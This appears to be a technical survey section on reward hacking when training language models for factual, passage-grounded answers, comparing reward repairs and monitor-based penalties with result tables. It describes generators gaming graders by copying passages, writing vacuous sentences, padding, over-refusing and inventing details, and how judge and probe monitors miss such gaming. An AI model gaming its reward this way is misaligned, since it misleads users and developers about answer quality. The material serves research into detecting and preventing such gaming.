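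People checking a faithfulness grader should see the passages but not the automatic score or the model's name, and they should see the original and trained answers in random order. They should mark whether the passages support each sentence and then which whole answer is more useful, since a copied or empty sentence can still count as supported. A random sample may contain too few errors to measure $q_0$ well. If 5% of sentences are unsupported, a random sample of 200 will include only about ten of them. Labelling extra sentences on which two graders disagree will find more, but the developer should then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

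## Changing the reward so that gaming pays less

With monitoring, a developer can tell when to stop a run, but improving the answers further requires a reward that is harder to game. Small additions to the usual reward have had mixed results. KL and copy penalties mostly replaced one shortcut with another, relevance terms helped in one study but not in a shorter reproduction, and ensembles couldn't remove a shortcut that all their graders rewarded. Other fixes change which sentences are rewarded, how training divides the reward within an answer, or whether the grader keeps learning along with the generator.

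### Paying only for the generator's own sentences

Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which Pham and colleagues propose, pays only for supported sentences that the generator has written itself. It also gives each sentence its own advantage instead of the answer's, and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged. Each sentence goes through three tests:

1. **Copying.** A sentence that counts as copied under the five-word rule earns 0.
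2. **Emptiness.** A vacuous sentence, which the checker accepts without the passages, earns 0.
3. **Support.** The checker reads the sentence with the passages and returns a probability $p$ that they support it. The sentence then earns

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right).$$

This credit is 0 at $p = 0.5$, 0.58 at $p = 0.75$, 0.93 at $p = 0.95$ and 1 at $p = 1$. A sentence that barely passes therefore gets much less credit than one with $p$ near 1.

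Training then compares each sentence with every other sentence in the group, including those in other answers. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all these credits, the sentence's advantage is

$$\frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The table shows a group of three answers to the Eiffel Tower question, with invented checker probabilities. The last column gives each answer's advantage under ordinary GRPO, using the share of supported sentences as the score.

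| Answer | Sentence | $p$ | Credit | ASC advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall." | 0.95 | 0.93 | +1.09 | +0.71 |
| A | "It has been open since 15 May 1889." | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.90 | +0.71 |
| A | "Its square base measures 125 metres on each side." | 0.99 | 0 (copied) | −1.12 | +0.71 |
| B | "The tower is 330 metres high, counting the aerials." | 0.95 | 0.93 | +1.09 | −1.41 |
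| B | "It first opened in May 1889." | 0.75 | 0.58 | +0.28 | −1.41 |
| B | "It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930." | 0.06 | 0 (unsupported) | −1.12 | −1.41 |
| C | "The Eiffel Tower has a height and an opening date." | 0.90 | 0 (vacuous) | −1.12 | +0.71 |

Ordinary GRPO reinforces the useless answer C as strongly as answer A, and discourages two good sentences in answer B because of the sentence about 1930. ASC reinforces the good sentences in A and B and discourages the other three.

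ASC also removes the reward for writing less. Under ordinary GRPO, deleting the sentence about 1930 would raise the advantage of the rest of answer B from −1.41 to 0. Under ASC, the same deletion would lower the advantage of B's sentence about the height from 1.09 to 0.94, because the group's mean credit would rise.

The example also shows some drawbacks. The plainest way to give the date, "It opened on 15 May 1889", would earn nothing because it counts as copied. Training can also discourage a supported sentence whose credit is below the group's mean, as would happen to "It first opened in May 1889" if the checker scored it 0.65 instead of 0.75. And none of the tests covers relevance, so "The base is a square with sides of 125 metres" would earn credit although the user didn't ask about the base.

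### Results for Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues trained their four models with ASC and tested each on all five question sets, which gives 20 settings. The share of the generator's own sentences that Gemma-4-31B judged unsupported fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by a median of 46%. Both measures improved in every setting, although the fall in the unsupported share was statistically significant in only 14. The table shows averages over the five question sets, before and after training.

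| Generator | Own sentences unsupported (%) | Own supported sentences per answer | Words copied (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7 → 2.9 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28.1 → 22.2 | 4.9 → 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0 → 5.4 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 29.8 → 24.0 | 5.3 → 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 → 10.9 | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38.0 → 24.8 | 4.7 → 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9 → 16.1 | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40.3 → 24.5 | 4.3 → 2.5 |

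Although the trained models write more sentences of their own, their error rate is low enough that the number of unsupported sentences per answer fell in 16 settings and didn't rise significantly in any. The improvement was slightly larger on the three question sets left out of training than on the other two, so the models hadn't just adapted to the training questions.

On three of the four models, rewarding each supported sentence separately, without the tests for copying and emptiness, produced a lower average error rate than ASC did. But the models trained this way copied more than the original models did and wrote fewer supported sentences of their own than the ASC models.

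Human checks confirmed part of the improvement. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, two annotators checked two randomly chosen sentences that Llama-3.1-8B had written itself, one from before training and one from after. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the ASC model's, a fall of about a quarter. On the same model and question set, the error rate measured by the judge, Gemma-4-31B, fell by 38%, from 27.9% to 17.4%. The judge may therefore overstate the gain, though 250 pairs are too few to be sure.

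Whole answers improved less clearly. Against the original models' answers, the ASC answers had a win rate of 51.0% with Gemma-4-31B as judge and 49.1% with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Annotators compared 75 pairs and preferred the ASC answer in 22 and the original in 12, a difference that could be due to chance. ASC still did better than the KL and copy penalties, which made the answers worse according to both judge models' ratings.

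### Which parts of the method matter

To see what each part contributes, Pham and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-9B with one part changed at a time. The last version in the table lacks both tests and gives every supported sentence the same reward.

| Version | Own sentences unsupported (%) | Own supported sentences per answer | Words copied (%) | Vacuous sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 27.9 |
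| Full ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 13.3 |
| No copying test | 2.5 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 11.2 |
| No emptiness test | 4.0 | 2.9 | 21.3 | 19.1 |
| One advantage for the whole answer | 4.0 | 3.3 | 25.1 | 18.3 |
| Same credit for all supported sentences | 3.5 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 12.8 |
| Neither test, same credit | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 25.7 |

Removing the copying test lowered the error rate further, but copying rose above its original level. A developer who looked only at errors would have dropped the one part of the method that prevents copying. The emptiness test affected accuracy as well as content. Without it, the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

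The benefit of graded credit is less certain. Two runs of full ASC with different random seeds had average error rates of 3.1% and 2.7%, so a difference of 0.6 points between versions is not much larger than the 0.4-point difference between these runs.

### What Authored-Sentence Credit still rewards

The copying test only matches strings of words, so a generator could take a sentence from the passages, change every fifth word and still earn credit. This didn't happen in these experiments. Only 9.2% of the ASC models' own sentences were just below the copying threshold, compared with 11.3% for the original models, and close paraphrases became rarer in 17 of the 20 settings. But training lasted only one pass through the questions, and longer training might produce such paraphrases.

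ASC also relies on its checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, for both the emptiness test and the support test. The emptiness test should catch phrases that the checker accepts whatever text they are paired with, possibly including ones like "the document discusses". It can't catch a false sentence that the checker accepts only when given the passages. If the checker is confidently wrong, graded credit makes this worse by giving the sentence almost full marks.

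The models also became too likely to answer. A statement that the passages don't contain the answer gets no reward if the checker labels it unsupported or vacuous, even when it is true. Most of the original models' refusals were on questions the passages didn't answer. The ASC models answered most of these questions, and when Gemma-4-31B compared the two responses, it usually chose the refusal, giving ASC a win rate of 32.3% over 181 pairs. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals but haven't tested one.

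ASC requires one more call to the checker for each sentence the generator writes itself, but no additional model. Training a 9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, two of which ran the checker.

### All-or-nothing rewards

Another fix gives the whole answer a single score but removes partial credit. The Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues is 1 if a language model finds nothing in the answer that contradicts documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. The generator answers from memory, without seeing the documents.

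Adding filler doesn't raise this reward. If a generator adds "Paris is the capital of France" to an answer, the answer still scores 0 if it contains a false claim and 1 if it is correct.

The experiments included Qwen3-8B, the model whose AlpacaEval score had fallen sharply after training on VeriScore. The table compares the two rewards.

| Measure | Original | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
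|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers (%) | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Wrong answers to short questions (%) | 60.6 | 42.3 | 27.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model stopped making were wrong. The reward also takes less computation, because the grader checks the whole answer in one pass instead of claim by claim. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that this made training two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

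Removing partial credit wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cutoff of 0.5, AlpacaEval scores still fell. Scores also fell when they rewarded the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict, because the model added true but less relevant statements. Both rewards split the answer into claims. Having the same grader rate the whole answer from 0 to 10 didn't work either, because the generator learned to write in styles that the grader overrated.

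A reward of 1 when every claim passes and 0 otherwise creates a new weakness, an incentive to say less. If an answer makes $T$ claims and each independently passes with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p^T$. At $p = 0.9$, the expected reward is 0.35 for ten claims and 0.59 for five. "I don't know" always gets a reward of 1 because it contradicts nothing.

The KL penalty is the main restraint on this incentive. In one comparison, a weight of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, while a weight of 0.003 prevented them. The researchers also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, which helps explain why the final scores on those benchmarks did not fall much.

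On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. The published percentages imply the following results per 100 questions:

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 18 |
| Wrong | 71 | 27 |
| No answer | 8 | 55 |

Giving up two correct answers to avoid 44 wrong ones is a good trade for most purposes. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was about the same as before training, so the model hadn't lost knowledge.

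The result may not carry over to RAG because the grader checks only for contradictions. It would pass the sentence about the 1930 record, along with any invented detail that the passages don't mention. A developer could instead require support for every claim, but that increases the pressure on the generator to write less, as Wang, Yang and colleagues showed.

All-or-nothing scores can also slow learning by producing more groups in which every answer gets the same score. If only 5% of a generator's answers are free of errors, all the answers in a group of eight will score 0 about 66% of the time.

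### A critic that learns to find errors

A fixed grader has fixed weaknesses that the generator can discover. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a second language model, the critic, alongside the generator. The critic reads an answer and picks one claim that is likely to be wrong, and an external validator checks it. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If it is right, the rewards are reversed.

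The method rests on the observation that an answer is fully correct only if its worst fact is correct. If $R(a, c)$ is 1 when fact $c$ in answer $a$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, checking every fact amounts to computing

$$\min_c R(a, c).$$

A perfect critic would always pick a wrong fact if there were one, so checking only the fact it picked would give the same result as checking every fact.

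Wu and colleagues tested the method on biographies of a set length. The validator was FActScore. They compared the method with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact, and ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model. Here are the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FActScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | None |
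| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | None |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC achieved the highest FActScore with 5.7 times fewer checks than FactTune-FS, though its biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts. The test set covered only 50 people. FActScore also both supplied the training signal and measured the result, so these figures wouldn't reveal any gaming of FActScore.

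Wu and colleagues tested two parts of the method in further runs with Qwen3-4B. When they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the trained model scored 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. When they kept the validator but froze the critic, the score rose to 0.825, above the full method's 0.817. But this generator raised its score partly by leaving facts out. It wrote 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with the full method.

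By the end of training, about 19% of the facts that the frozen critic flagged were wrong, compared with about 40% for the critic that kept learning. The frozen critic was hardly better than choosing at random, since about 18% of its generator's facts on the test biographies were wrong.

A learning critic can still miss errors, and an answer with several mistakes earns the full reward if the critic names a correct fact instead of one of the mistakes. The critic also starts from the same base model as the generator, so it may be less likely to flag a false date that both have learned.

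In RAG, the validator could check the retrieved passages instead of Wikipedia, and the critic could pick out the sentence most likely to be unsupported. This would increase the incentive to copy, because a copied sentence would nearly always pass. The fixed length in these experiments also limited how much a generator could gain by writing less. If length could vary, the reward would probably need to credit useful content separately.

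### Monitors that penalise gaming

A developer can also keep a flawed reward and add a monitor that looks for gaming. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tried this with Qwen3-4B on one-paragraph biographies. Their reward summed a correctness score (the share of claims that Wikipedia supported), a detail score (the number of claims divided by 15, capped at 1) and a quality score from a language model. It also penalised overly simple prose.

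The researchers then created a flaw in the reward by doubling the weight of the detail score. The generator learned to fill its biographies with invented dates, places and awards. The table gives average scores from ten training runs per method, except for the untrained model.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
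| Double weight on detail, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| With basic judge monitor | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| With improved judge monitor | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| With basic probe monitor | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| With improved probe monitor | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The basic judge, Qwen3-235B, received a general description of reward hacking and of the scoring system, but no hint about the flaw. Each biography it flagged lost reward equal to the value of its three scores. This penalty had no useful effect, probably because the judge could hardly tell which biographies gamed the reward. In a test on 93 biographies, it flagged 29% of those that did and 25% of the others.

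Wong and colleagues then used a more capable judge, lowered the suspicion threshold for flagging biographies, and replaced the 500 hardest subjects with easier ones. They counted a biography as gaming if its correctness score was below 0.20 and its detail score was above 0.70. The improved monitor cut the share of such biographies by 86.2 percentage points, and this reduction required both the stronger judge and the lower threshold.

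The probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations, did much worse. It had learned from a separate set of labelled hallucinations. In a test beforehand it caught 68% of the gamed biographies, but it caught only about 30% of those that appeared during the generator's training. An improved version, which among other changes excluded flagged answers from the update instead of penalising them, reduced gaming by only 9 points.

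Correcting the weights to be equal gave a correctness score of 0.49, compared with 0.32 for the best monitor. A monitor is therefore most useful against flaws the developer hasn't identified, and these results suggest testing it first on gamed answers from an unmonitored run.

Equal weights are not a complete safeguard either. The three scores add up to 1.40 for the generator trained with equal weights and 1.46 for the one that invented facts, so equal weights would still give the second generator a higher reward. The run with equal weights turned out well because the generator didn't learn to invent facts, but it might in a longer run.

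### Comparing the repairs

Only Pham and colleagues tested their method on answers written from retrieved passages. The other methods trained generators that wrote from memory, so a RAG developer would need to adapt and retest them.

| Repair | Shortcut closed | Evidence | Cost | Shortcut left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authored-Sentence Credit | Copying, vacuous sentences, unjustified refusals | Four generators on five question sets, with some human labels | One extra check per sentence the generator writes itself | Close paraphrase, irrelevant detail, answering when the passages don't, sentences the checker wrongly passes |
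| Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward | Padding with true but irrelevant or trivial claims | Two generators, with automatic scores only | Web retrieval in advance, then one grader call per answer | Very short answers, needless refusals, false claims the documents don't mention |
| RLAC | Avoiding the errors that a fixed critic looks for | Two generators on short biographies, with FActScore used for both training and evaluation | Training a second model, but far fewer checks than verifying every fact | Copying, errors the critic misses, errors in the validator |
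| Improved judge monitor | Inventing facts to add detail | One generator, ten runs | A strong judge for every answer, and some false alarms | Gaming the judge doesn't recognise |
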